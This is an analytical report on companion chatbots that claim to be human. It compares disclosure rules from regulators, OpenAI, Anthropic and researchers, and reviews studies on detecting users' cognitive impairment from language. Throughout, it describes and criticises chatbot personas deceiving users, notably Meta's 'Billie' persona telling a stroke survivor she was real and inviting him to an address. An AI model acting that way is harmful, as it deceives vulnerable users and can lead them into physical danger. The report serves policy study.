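The strictest position is that a companion must never say it is human, whatever the user wants. Lawmakers in Connecticut and Washington came closest to it when they required reasonable measures against such claims. The advantage of a ban is that nobody has to judge what a user meant. Most people check indirectly whether they are talking to an AI, and models often fail to say they are AI even when asked directly, so a rule that depends on interpreting the question will often fail too. A ban would also restrict fiction less than one might expect, because a character can live a human life for many chapters without saying he is human. But a regulator would still have to interpret some claims. If a chatbot writes a story in which a tired nurse says "I'm only human", nobody is deceived, and the regulator would have to recognise that the character is making the claim, not the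 chatbot.

Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that a chatbot must say it is an AI when a user asks, but may otherwise stay in its role. They want the model itself to answer because app builders can leave out a label, and a phone call has no screen to show one. They also argue that this rule leaves the choice with users, who can stay in a story as long as they like and leave it by asking. In their sample reply, the chatbot steps out of the role, says it is an AI and offers to carry on. If a user tells the chatbot to say it is human and later asks whether it is an AI, it must still say that it is.

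The third position would let adults choose a companion that never breaks character. A woman who asks for a character who will always insist he is human has not been deceived, since she arranged the pretence herself. A company that interrupts it anyway is claiming to know what she wants better than she does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives this reasoning some support in the latest edition of its rules for its models, where it warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" risks paternalism (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

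The last position, and by far the easiest of the four to reject, is to leave personas unrestricted, as Meta's internal standards did when Horwitz reported on them. Meta has not explained why. The best defense is probably that adults know what a chatbot is, the screen labels it as one, and no company can write a rule for every sentence a persona might produce. But Meta wrote rules for far smaller matters, so it could have written one about claiming to be a person, and the label did not stop Wongbandue from packing for a trip to meet a chatbot.

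### What companies have published

OpenAI's rules are the most detailed, though they cover its models in general, not companions in particular. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) made honesty a default that a developer or user could override with an explicit instruction, but not with a hint. In one example, a developer names its chatbot Fred and wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4. Fred may say it isn't sure what powers it, but in the approved answer it still calls itself "just a bot". The example allows a developer to hide which model it uses, but doesn't settle whether the developer may hide that the chatbot is a model. OpenAI added that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, so it relied partly on policing developers.

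That edition also let a model answer pleasantries like "how are you?" naturally, as long as this was unlikely to make the user think it was human. A made-up statement did not count as a lie if the user had no "reasonable expectation of truth". OpenAI's example was a satirical news article. The phrase also fits a user who has set up a story, but not Wongbandue, who kept asking whether Billie was real because he expected a true answer.

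OpenAI has revised the rules since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, and a persona's system prompt often doesn't cover questions about identity. The new edition is based on five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that poses as a woman with an apartment weakens that ability.

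Mowshowitz, a blogger who compared the new edition of the Model Spec with an older one, found the order of authority between OpenAI, developers and users fundamentally unchanged. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, so an adult can probably still ask for a chatbot that never breaks its human character and get one. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

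Anthropic's position is closer to that of the UK researchers. Under the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely, and role-play the user sets up does not count as lying. Character.AI displays "This is A.I." on its chat screen. Gausen and colleagues note that the type is small and suggest the design may be meant to protect immersion while technically meeting the transparency rules.

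All these rules and labels concern truthfulness or identity, and none covers giving a user an address or arranging to meet. The closest is a rule in OpenAI's October 2025 edition against encouraging delusions or mania, which neither developers nor users could override. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The approved reply suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, and does not look up flights. A chatbot that gave Wongbandue a door code would arguably have broken this rule. But the rule is written for a user who already has a false belief when the conversation starts, and Wongbandue got his from Billie.

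### Levels of deception

Some researchers think companies should decide how much pretence a product needs before they decide what it may say. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) define four levels based on how human the systems claim to be. They call the framework a preliminary draft.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it is acceptable |
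|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A silent robot vacuum cleaner | Suits machines for cleaning, delivery or rescue |
| 1 | Human features, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that speaks but says it is just a robot | Should be the standard for most products |
| 2 | Aims of its own, implied and never corrected | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Needs a strong reason, such as better learning |
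| 3 | Feelings, beliefs or a lasting self | Replika, which tells users it loves and misses them | Rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide |

A single sentence can move a system several levels. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" goes from Level 0 to Level 3, because it has claimed to feel love. If it adds that it is a robot and cannot love anything, it drops to Level 1. This implies that a companion can disclose that it is a machine without becoming cold and mechanical. Babel and colleagues leave open whether relief from loneliness could justify Replika's place at the top level, given the risk of attachment and addiction.

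The levels rank claims about a system's mind, but Wongbandue went to the station because of claims about the world. A companion that says "I'm an AI, and I missed you today" is arguably still at Level 3 because it claims a feeling, but the sentence gives nobody a reason to travel. A persona that gave an address and a train time without showing emotion might only reach Level 2. A company that used the levels to decide what to fix first could easily start with the less dangerous message.

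### Whether users have agreed to the fiction

Babel and colleagues would require explicit consent at every level, and they don't accept a clause buried in a user agreement as consent. They propose that the system talk with the person before use begins, explaining who is involved, what it is for, which methods it may use and what could go wrong, with examples to make sure the person has understood. If Meta had done this, Wongbandue would have learned that Billie was software before it began flirting with him.

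Consent is a good argument when someone has really given it. Wongbandue never did, and Micky Small says that she didn't either.

Shanahan and colleagues' account of chatbots as role-players can mislead people here. It describes how a model produces its words, which is the same whether or not the user knows about the role. A theatre audience knows that the actor is playing a part, but a chatbot's user may not. A company that defends a false answer by saying the chatbot was playing a part hasn't shown that the user knew this.

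The harder case is a user who agreed to the fiction but has since forgotten that it is one. Suppose that in January a woman asks a chatbot to play a ship's doctor in a romance and never to break character. Her memory gets worse during the spring. By June she still writes to the doctor every evening but no longer remembers inventing him, and she asks whether he is a real man. Under the third position, the chatbot should say yes, because she told it never to break character.

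Her consent in January cannot justify that answer. People must be able to withdraw consent, and she can't withdraw from an arrangement she doesn't know exists. The most natural way for her to find out is to ask whether the doctor is real, but she instructed the chatbot to answer that question falsely.

A defender could reply that people often sensibly bind their later selves, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas once he heard the Sirens. But Ulysses still knew why he was tied up, while the woman in June does not know why her old instruction is in place, and that instruction now keeps her from finding out.

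An adult can still turn down optional reminders and ask for a character who never mentions AI unless she seriously wants to know. The only thing she should not be able to waive is a true answer to a sincere question. This limits her very little as long as she remembers the arrangement, because then she has no sincere question to ask.

Babel and colleagues would also accept consent from a guardian. A daughter might agree on her mother's behalf to a chatbot playing a ship's doctor, but that would not make her mother a knowing participant in the story. Whether carers may ever tell people with dementia comforting untruths is a separate and older dispute.

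### Recognising a sincere question

The rule is only useful if a chatbot can tell a sincere question from a line of dialogue. The most useful clue is whether the user set up a story. If nobody did, the question isn't dialogue, and the company can check this in the conversation without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

Other clues are less certain. Phrases like "wait, just checking" and "out of character" usually mean that the user has stepped outside the story, as do details from the user's own life, such as a wife, a stroke or Saturday's train. Repeating a question that has been answered is another sign, because a worried person asks again, while a player usually moves the plot along. Wongbandue's messages had several of these features. No single clue is conclusive, since a novelist may well write about a man who has had a stroke.

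A chatbot will therefore often have to act on a suspicion, and how strong the suspicion must be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the question is sincere, H the harm of staying in character with someone who wants the truth, and L the loss from breaking character with someone who is playing. Breaking character is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L / (L + H).

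If a false answer to a sincere question is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption, the chatbot should disclose that it is an AI whenever the chance of sincerity is above 1%. The 99 is invented, and nobody has measured either harm. But if a false answer is much worse than an interruption, a company can't wait until it is fairly sure the user is sincere. The threshold should also fall as the potential harm rises. When a user mentions a journey, a false answer could do more harm, so the chatbot should disclose on a weaker suspicion. In a long story about vampires, where nothing outside the story depends on the answer, the chance of sincerity and the potential harm are both small, and the chatbot can stay in character.

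In a detective story about androids, the question "Are you human?" might come up in every scene, and a chatbot that broke character each time to say it was an AI would spoil the story. If the user has already heard the truth and returned to the story, the next such question is probably part of it. This inference is weaker for someone with a failing memory, who may have forgotten the earlier answer.

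When it is unclear whether a user is asking about the chatbot or the character it plays, the chatbot can answer both questions. It can first say that it is an AI, then that the character in the story is human. It could also politely ask which one the user meant, but a confused user might find that harder to follow than a plain answer.

### Why meetings need their own rule

A user can enjoy a chatbot's claim to be human as part of a story, but can enjoy an invitation to a real place that way only by staying at home. An invitation becomes dangerous when the user could follow it. No one can follow "Meet me at the castle gate when the moon rises", because the castle doesn't exist, but Wongbandue could follow Billie's invitation because it included an address.

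An address given by a chatbot can put the user at risk whether or not it exists. A false address can still get the user to set out, and Wongbandue was hurt on the way. A real one may lead the user to a stranger's door. A filter that only checked addresses against a map would therefore miss one of these risks.

Stories set in real cities are more difficult. Two characters in a romance may agree to meet under the clock at Grand Central at eight. The distinction depends on whether the companion is inviting a character or the user. A user writing as a Victorian governess is receiving the invitation in character, whereas a user writing as himself about this Saturday is being invited personally.

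An invitation to meet is not acceptable even if the chatbot has said it is an AI, as the allegations about Jonathan Gavalas's drive to the airport suggest. The user's consent doesn't help much either. A user who agrees to hear a character claim to be human loses nothing if he remembers the agreement. But to consent properly to a meeting, he would have to know that nobody will come, and then the invitation would have no purpose except as a line in a story.

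OpenAI's latest rules contain a principle that could be extended to this problem. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that "GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone has explicitly instructed it otherwise. OpenAI seems to have had in mind AI systems that carry out tasks on computers. But a chatbot that sends a user a time and place to meet is in much the same position as a system that can't tell whether it is being tested. The conversation may be part of a story, but the user could still take a real train to the meeting.

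Companies should therefore forbid personas to propose or accept any meeting that a user could try to attend, however the user has set up the conversation. The ban must cover vague acceptances. If a man writes that he is coming on Saturday and the persona answers "I can't wait", it has agreed to meet him. The honest reply is that the persona is a computer program and nobody will be there.

Companions could still suggest many activities under the rule. A chatbot could encourage someone to go to a café and offer to talk on the phone while they are there, because it can keep that promise. A museum could run a treasure hunt in which a fictional smuggler sends visitors from room to room, because the visitors know it is a game and somebody has checked the route. Neither safeguard is present when a persona makes up an address during a conversation.

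### Three exchanges

In the first exchange, a woman asks a chatbot to write a vampire story with her. She plays an innkeeper and the chatbot plays Anton, a pale stranger. The innkeeper asks Anton whether he is human. He swears that he is and asks her to meet him at the old mill at midnight.

The second takes place in a general messaging app. A man has been flirting for a week with a persona that has a woman's name and photograph, and neither has mentioned a story. He writes that she seems too good to be true and asks, with a winking emoji, whether she is real. The persona answers that she is very real and he should come and find out.

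In the third, the same man writes that he has looked up the trains for Saturday. He asks whether she is a real person and where she lives.

| Position | Vampire story | Winking question | Saturday's train |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human claims at all | Anton may not swear he is human | The persona may not say it is real | The persona may not say it is a person |
| Truth when asked | Disclose if every direct question counts; stay in character if only sincere ones do | Disclose, because the question may be sincere | Disclose |
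| Adults may choose unbroken fiction | Anton may swear he is human | Disclose, because he has not chosen a fiction | Disclose, unless he once asked for an unbroken character |
| No restrictions | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer |
| Added rule on meetings | The mill is allowed | "Come and find out" is forbidden | Say that nobody will be there |

People who otherwise agree differ over the vampire story. Gausen and colleagues list "Are you human?" among the questions that always require disclosure, and they make no exception for fiction. Read literally, their rules would make Anton tell the innkeeper that he is a language model. Anthropic's rule covers only sincere questions, so it would let him lie to her, as the woman asked. Anthropic's approach seems better here because nobody is in doubt about what Anton is. But it relies on the model's judgment, and models differ greatly in how they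 handle even simple identity questions. A company whose model often misjudges sincerity would do better to follow the stricter rule, even though it would spoil some scenes.

The man's winking tone is a poor guide to whether he means the question. He may not know himself how serious he is, and people often joke about what they would be embarrassed to ask plainly. Unless he has said that they are playing out a story, the chatbot should treat the question as sincere. It can answer lightly, saying that it is an AI and that he has excellent instincts, and the flirtation can continue if he wants it to.

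If the man did ask in the spring for a persona that never breaks character, that request becomes dangerous in the third exchange. Two days before his train leaves, the third position would allow the persona to tell him that she is a person. A defender of that position could add an exception for real journeys, but would then be accepting that some questions should be answered truthfully whatever the user said earlier, which is close to the second position.

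How a persona answers questions about being human would not settle what it says about where it lives. A persona that said it was an AI could still say it would wait for him on the platform, so a company has to apply the last row of the table whichever of the other rows it adopts.

### Fiction, and people who never ask

Some users value companions that stay in character, and they may object that even an occasional disclosure would spoil the story. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge that immersive uses benefit from obscuring the AI, which is why they would require disclosure only when a user asks directly. There is also some evidence that people can enjoy a character they have been told is artificial. In 2024, when its screen already carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up, Character.AI reported handling 20,000 queries a second. But a small notice at the edge of the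 screen is much less intrusive than a character who stops to explain himself, so this figure can't show how many users would leave under a stricter rule.

Users who want a character to deny being an AI even when they seriously ask have the most to lose from a rule against such denials. There may be a few of them, and they value the denial. But a company can't allow it for them without also allowing it for the woman who has forgotten that her ship's doctor is an AI, because both would send the same message. A true answer disappoints the first group for a moment, and it may be the only way the woman can learn what she is talking to.

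The opposite objection is that disclosure on request fails people who never think to ask. Gausen and colleagues admit this, but argue that fraudsters who use a disclosing model must either risk a victim asking or spend effort on suppressing the answer, which gives some protection even to victims who never ask. They also suggest public campaigns encouraging people to ask. Neither would do much for the user of a commercial companion, because its operator isn't trying to hide from the police and a campaign is least likely to help someone who forgets it.

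A company can do more by disclosing that the chatbot is not human before users ask. Visible labels can inform people who don't ask, if they look at them. The chatbot can also say that it is not a person when a user's messages show that he has misunderstood and may act on it. For example, a man might ask which station is nearest, or say that he has told his wife about his new friend in New York. He hasn't asked whether the friend exists, but his plans show what he believes more clearly than most questions would.

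Unprompted disclosure of this kind disrupts fiction less than a reminder every three hours, because it depends on what the user is about to do. A woman whose role-play with Anton stays at the inn all evening would never see it.

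## Whether a chatbot can recognise signs of cognitive impairment

A companion chatbot can adapt to a user's impairment only if something in the conversation reveals it. The user may say that he has had a stroke, feels confused or keeps getting lost. He may also show signs of impairment, such as asking the same question three times in ten minutes. Failing that, software can try to infer impairment from statistics about his language, such as how varied his vocabulary is. Researchers have mostly studied these statistics, which are probably the least useful of the three signals to a companion company.

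### What users say, and how the conversation goes

A current language model can easily understand "I had a stroke and I get confused", even with several words misspelt. Telling whom such a statement describes, and whether it is literal, is harder. "He has dementia and he's up all night" probably comes from a carer, a novelist may be writing in a character's voice, and "I'm losing my mind" usually means the user is having a bad day. The surrounding messages often make the meaning clear. More seriously, many impaired people never mention a problem, because they are embarrassed or unaware of it, so the absence of such a statement is weak evidence that a user is unimpaired.

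Repetition, losing track of the conversation and confusion about time can be signs of cognitive impairment that the user doesn't mention. A chatbot has the information it needs to notice them, because the company's servers keep the time and a complete record of the conversation. *Atypical Repetition in Daily Conversation on Different Days for Detecting Alzheimer Disease*, a study of calls made by a telephone monitoring service, looked for people who repeated themselves on different days. A companion chatbot that keeps old messages could also compare conversations from different days.

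These signs also have innocent explanations. People retell favourite stories, and someone who writes "good morning" at ten at night may work nights. A user may repeat a question because the chatbot gave an evasive answer or lost track of the conversation. It is a stronger sign of impairment if the user asks what day it is, gets a clear answer, and asks again a few minutes later. Nobody seems to have published error rates for such signs in conversations with companion chatbots.

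### How software finds impairment in language

Trouble finding words may be the earliest language sign of Alzheimer's disease, according to *A systematic literature review of automatic Alzheimer’s disease detection from speech*. A person who can't think of the word "cupboard" may write "the thing" or "it", so software counts pronouns and nouns. In *Automated free speech analysis reveals distinct markers of Alzheimer’s and frontotemporal dementia*, people with Alzheimer's used fewer nouns and more common words than healthy people when describing a typical day.

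Vocabulary is also easy to measure. One method divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The dog chased the cat" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. The ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so researchers have to compare texts of similar length. Software can also measure how long sentences are and how often one clause sits inside another. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping* also lists repetition, loss of coherence, slower speech and longer pauses.

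A typed chat lacks the pauses and tone of voice found in speech. Typing rhythm might replace some of that information. *Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Park, 2024) compared the smartphone typing of 47 people with mild cognitive impairment and 64 healthy people. But to use typing rhythm, a company would have to record keystrokes as well as messages, which is considerably more intrusive.

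To build a detector, researchers need language samples from people whose diagnosis they know. Many use recordings from the ADReSS challenge, a public competition held in 2020. It has 156 recordings, half of them from people with Alzheimer's disease, and its successor, ADReSSo, has 237. Each speaker describes the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene from a standard language test.

In the usual procedure, software transcribes the recording and turns the transcript into numbers, either by counting features like those above or by using a language model to produce an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Researchers then use labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, to identify which patterns of numbers go with a diagnosis. They test it on people whose recordings were not used in training.

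### High scores on familiar recordings

*Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 274 speech recordings and tested on another 119. The classifier labelled 92.4% of the test recordings correctly using both sound and words, and 85.7% using words alone, which is the more relevant figure for a typed chat. The impaired people it missed tended to have milder impairment than those it identified, and mildly impaired people are the most likely to be using a companion app by themselves.

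The 92.4% result may also be partly due to luck. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of classifier, and the one that scored highest on the test recordings had scored lowest in the trials during training, with 77%. They also trained the system on one challenge's recordings and tested it on the other's, and accuracy stayed above 91%. They describe the two sets as coming from different groups of speakers, but Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* that both challenges took their recordings from a single older collection, the Pitt Corpus. The test was therefore much less independent than it appears, and some speakers may be in both sets.

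Sun and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 56 English recordings from a separate collection, in which people described the same picture. Their best model scored 0.745 on a measure that weights both groups equally and has a maximum of 1. Models trained on recordings with background noise removed did better on their own data but generally worse on the new recordings, apparently because they had learned something about the noise removal.

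Speech screening is less reliable when the language or the task changes. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used four collections of recordings in English and Mandarin, training on three and testing on the fourth. Of the 70 markers they examined, 59 rose with impairment in some collections and fell in others. For example, impaired people were silent for more of the recording in three collections but for less of it in the other. The share of pronouns was one of the few markers that rose with impairment in all four.

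Lu and colleagues' text-based model had an average AUC of 0.769. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen impaired person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unimpaired one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across collections, the AUC ranged from 0.520 to 0.968. A company that installed this model in a new app could not know in advance how well it would perform.

Detection is less accurate when the speakers include people with mild impairment. The system in Cui, Wu and colleagues' *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (2026) was 89.3% accurate on the ADReSS recordings, which include nobody with mild cognitive impairment. The team then recorded 166 people in Beijing and used the system to classify them as having normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. Accuracy fell to between 51% and 64%, depending on the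 speaking task, partly because sorting people into three groups is harder than sorting them into two. Accuracy was highest when people talked for three minutes about their family, hobbies and health, the task most like a chat with a companion chatbot.

Some published scores are higher than any of these. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026) cites a system with 97% accuracy, but the review also calls poor performance on new datasets and languages a persistent challenge.

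### Typed conversations

The test most similar to a companion chat is *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (Gautam, Sargent and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot held written interviews with 153 Americans aged 55 or over about their work, family, friendships and daily lives. Before the interview, each participant had answered the question "Do you believe you're experiencing cognitive decline?", and 53 had said yes. The researchers then tried to predict that answer from the interview.

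The best method, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was right about 23 of the 31 people it had not seen before (74%). Answering "no" for everyone would have been right about 20. With so few people, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 57% to 86%. The researchers tried 18 combinations of model and method on the same 31 people, so the best result is more likely to be partly due to luck.

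It is also unclear what the software detected, since the participants had reported a belief about themselves and had no diagnosis. The interview text barely predicted people's performance on a timed letter-comparison task, the study's only objective measure of cognition. It better predicted neuroticism, a tendency to worry. A detector built this way might therefore flag people who worry about their memory and miss those who are no longer aware of their memory problems. Questionnaires and other structured measures predicted the participants' answers better than the interview did, with 27 of 31 correct, though some of these measures covered much the same thing as the answers they were predicting.

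Everyday writing also contains some signs of cognitive impairment. Darchi, Pinter and Sadeh (2025), in *Finding clues for Alzheimer's disease in online language*, compared Reddit posts by 20 people who said they had Alzheimer's disease and 22 similar users. The people with Alzheimer's included fewer details of particular events and used more emotional and social words, though more of these words would also be expected from anyone who is flirting. These are differences between group averages, and the study gives no error rate for judging an individual.

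*A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques for Early Detection* describes an experiment by Mirheidari and colleagues in which 55 stroke survivors talked to a virtual agent. Most of their strokes had been mild. The software correctly identified 75% of those with cognitive impairment and 73% of those without it.

### How many flagged users would be unimpaired

Even with a fairly accurate detector, most of the people flagged will be unimpaired if few of the people checked are impaired. Sensitivity is the share of impaired people a detector flags, and specificity is the share of unimpaired people it does not flag. Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025) pooled the published results in *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* and found a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77%.

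If s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the share of users who are impaired, then the share of flagged users who are unimpaired is

(1 − c)(1 − p) / [sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)].

About 11% of older adults in the United States have Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia, according to Taherinezhad and colleagues (2026). The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 users at that rate and at 1%, the rate we assume for an app with mostly younger users.

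| Out of 10,000 users | 11% impaired | 1% impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired users | 1,100 | 100 |
| Impaired and flagged | 880 | 80 |
| Impaired and missed | 220 | 20 |
| Unimpaired but flagged | 2,047 | 2,277 |
| Share of flagged users who are unimpaired | 70% | 97% |

For half of the flags to be correct in the app with younger users, specificity would have to be about 99.2%. Checking people repeatedly would falsely flag more of them. If errors were independent from week to week, 65% of unimpaired users would receive at least one false flag within four weeks (1 − 0.77⁴). In practice the errors would not be independent, because a person who writes unusually tends to do so every week. Fewer than 65% of unimpaired users would then receive false flags, but the same people would keep getting them.

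The calculation is only a rough guide. The pooled figures are for mild cognitive impairment, while the 11% is for dementia, which is probably easier to detect. Jafari and colleagues found no statistical sign that the studies disagreed, yet specificity was 59% in one study and 95% in another. All the studies analysed speech, mostly from set tasks, so a detector for typed chat could easily do worse.

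### Other reasons for unusual writing

Many things besides cognitive impairment affect the markers. Someone writing in a second language may use simpler words, shorter sentences and the wrong verb endings. Dyslexia affects spelling, and a person with poor eyesight may hit the wrong keys and not notice. Aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, is especially misleading because it can cause severe trouble finding words in someone whose memory and judgment are largely intact.

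Alcohol and fatigue also temporarily make people repeat themselves and lose track of the conversation, and companion users often write late at night. A warning sign is still partly valid in these cases, since a drunk or exhausted person may also need a plain answer before setting off to meet someone. But it would be wrong to record that person as having a lasting impairment.

Autocorrect mostly hides signs of cognitive impairment by fixing misspellings that a detector might use, though it sometimes inserts a word that makes no sense. Having an AI assistant polish messages could remove most of these signs.

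A companion chatbot could avoid some of these errors by comparing users' messages with their own past writing. Dyslexia and a foreign mother tongue affect old and new messages alike, so a marked change is more informative than a low score. *Detecting Dementia Using Lexical Analysis* (Pattison, Begde and Wilcockson, 2026) made a similar comparison between the language of earlier and later books, using 33 novels by Terry Pratchett, who had a rare form of dementia. Few people leave such an orderly record, and a company would have to keep years of intimate messages to make the comparison. Even then, it could not tell whether a change came from cognitive decline or from a new phone, a bereavement or a course of medication.

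### Systems that already infer age and distress

Companies already infer things about users from their behaviour. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system in ChatGPT that estimates whether a user is under 18, using signals such as when the account is active and how old it is. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. That figure does not cover adults misclassified as minors.

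Age is much easier to predict than impairment, because developers can check their predictions against people's dates of birth. OpenAI also lets adults prove their age with a selfie or an identity document if its system misjudges them. A healthy 70-year-old wrongly flagged as impaired has no comparable proof. She would need a clinical assessment, and Wongbandue's family had to wait three months for a first screening.

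The base-rate problem is extreme for systems that look for distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It cautioned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimate considerably. At that rate, a detector with the pooled sensitivity and specificity above would be wrong about more than 99% of the users it flagged. Detection is easier when users say they are in crisis, as they often do, or mention an impairment.

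### Objections to inferring health from chats

A user who tells a companion chatbot about her day has not asked to be tested for dementia. The company could ask permission first, but the users it most wants to identify may not understand or remember what they agreed to. Those who understand the request best and know they are impaired could tell the chatbot themselves, without being tested.

European law strictly limits screening users for cognitive impairment. Data that reveal a person's health belong to a special category, which a company may use only with explicit consent or under one of a few other exceptions. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data from online pharmacy orders can count as health data even when the medicine is only probably for the customer. By that reasoning, a score for likely dementia would probably be health data even though most people with a high score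 are well. In the United States, HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not companion apps. Washington State's My Health My Data Act does cover health information that a company infers from other data.

Wrongly labelling a user as cognitively impaired could do harm. An app might tell a healthy woman that she has dementia, or a relative who wants control of her money might use the label to get it. Users who know that the company screens their chats may also stop mentioning memory trouble, and the company would lose its most reliable signal of impairment.

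The most serious objection to having chatbots detect cognitive impairment is that it could produce a list of easily confused people, which would be valuable to anyone who wants to exploit them. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a US criminal charge over selling consumers' data to mail fraudsters, many of whose victims were elderly. A companion company could misuse such a list without selling it, for example by profiting from subscription renewals, which the users who most need repeated reminders that they are talking to a chatbot are also the least likely to notice.

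### Responses that need no diagnosis

These objections are weaker if the chatbot only restates the truth. Restricting an account or contacting a relative requires good evidence, because a mistake could seriously harm the user. Telling an unimpaired user "I'm a computer program, so nobody will be at that address" takes up only a few seconds of their time.

The previous section's rule for sincere questions also applies here. If failing to tell an impaired user the truth is again 99 times as bad as giving a needless reminder, the chatbot should restate the truth whenever the chance of impairment is above 1%. In the app with younger users, about 3% of flagged users would be impaired, so a flag would be enough reason to give the reminder, even though about 97% of flags would be wrong.

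But the same arithmetic makes the detector almost pointless for this purpose. Among the older users in the table, about 3% of those the software did not flag would also be impaired, so the chatbot should tell them too. When a response is this easy to give, a company can give it to every user who seems about to act on a false belief, such as anyone who asks a persona for directions, without estimating anybody's cognition or storing a score.

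A chatbot that reacts to "I had a stroke" is processing health data, but the company received that data when the user sent the message and has to handle it lawfully whether or not the chatbot reacts. Using it to answer him properly is much closer to what he would expect than using it to build a profile. Constant reminders that the chatbot is not human can become patronising, which is a reason to base them on what the user is planning and not on his age or writing style.

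### The signals in Wongbandue's messages

Wongbandue told the Billie persona about his stroke and his confusion, which is the clearest kind of signal. In Horwitz's account, he did so before the persona proposed a meeting. He was talking about himself rather than telling a story, and a simple search for the word "stroke" would probably have found the statement.

The conversation was more ambiguous. He repeatedly asked whether Billie was real, which could mean he was not retaining the answers, but asking again was also sensible because he had good reason to doubt them. The questions were stronger evidence that he needed to know whether Billie was real than that his memory was impaired.

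His language would have been the hardest signal to interpret. He wrote "Billie you are so sweets" and "I am.going to have. a heart attack", and Horwitz describes many of his messages as garbled. The stroke, a more recent decline or a phone keyboard might explain this. He had also arrived in the United States speaking no English, although he later earned a degree there. A classifier trained on descriptions of a kitchen could hardly have separated these causes in a flirtatious conversation of about a thousand words, many of them written by the chatbot. Meta could have looked for a change by comparing the messages with his years of late-night chats with friends in Thailand, but that would have required searching his private correspondence.

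He had already mentioned his stroke in the chat, so none of that was necessary. The model produced its next reply from text that included what he had said, and the reply was another flirtatious message.

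## How a companion should respond to signs of impairment

Once a user has mentioned a stroke and confusion, a companion chatbot has several alternatives to flirting. The mildest is to write more plainly, and the most drastic is to block him from the app. The more a response restricts the user, the more harm it does if the company is wrong about his impairment.

| Response | What it could achieve | Cost if the user is not impaired |
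|---|---|---|
| Short, plain sentences and a repeated statement that it is an AI | He hears the truth in a form he can use | A few seconds, and perhaps a feeling of being talked down to |
| Ending romantic or sexual content | Removes a motive for travel or secrecy | The loss of something an adult chose |
| Refusing and correcting a plan to visit or pay the persona | Removes his reason for going or paying | An interrupted story |
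| Encouraging him to talk to someone he trusts | Someone who knows him may hear about the plan | Mild annoyance |
| Alerting a contact he chose in advance | Reaches his family when he has told them nothing | Exposure of his private life |
| Limiting the account | Ends contact with a persona he cannot stop believing in | The loss of company he values |

### Plain language, romance and plans

A repeated disclosure works best as a plain statement in the same few words each time, such as "I'm a computer program." *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot safety for older people, includes a policy for safety filters that draws on eldercare guidelines. For users who indicate cognitive impairment, the policy calls for empathetic replies and rules out adversarial "reality-checking" and quizzes about memory. A chatbot should therefore not begin the disclosure with "As I told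 you yesterday."

This policy allows a chatbot to tell a man that his girlfriend is software, though it could be read as forbidding that. The chatbot is correcting an impression it gave him about itself, and he doesn't have to admit that his memory is failing. Nobody seems to have tested which wording impaired users understand or remember best.

Ending romance is harder to justify. An adult with a memory problem may know that the companion is a program and enjoy flirting with it. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users grieved, and the company soon restored it for existing customers. A company that ended romance for everyone who mentioned a stroke would cause the same kind of grief solely because of users' health. The chatbot should instead stop flirting when a user shows signs of believing that it is a real person, because he has not agreed to flirt with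 a program. It should not resume until he understands what it is.

A milder rule, that a persona must wait for the user to start any romance, would have been enough for Wongbandue. He never asked for romance, so the persona would have remained an older sister. His widow, Linda, told Horwitz that she could accept an AI that guided someone out of a slump, but asked what right companies had to put "this romantic thing" into social media. Meta had commercial reasons for doing so. According to two people familiar with the meetings, Mark Zuckerberg complained to managers that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring.

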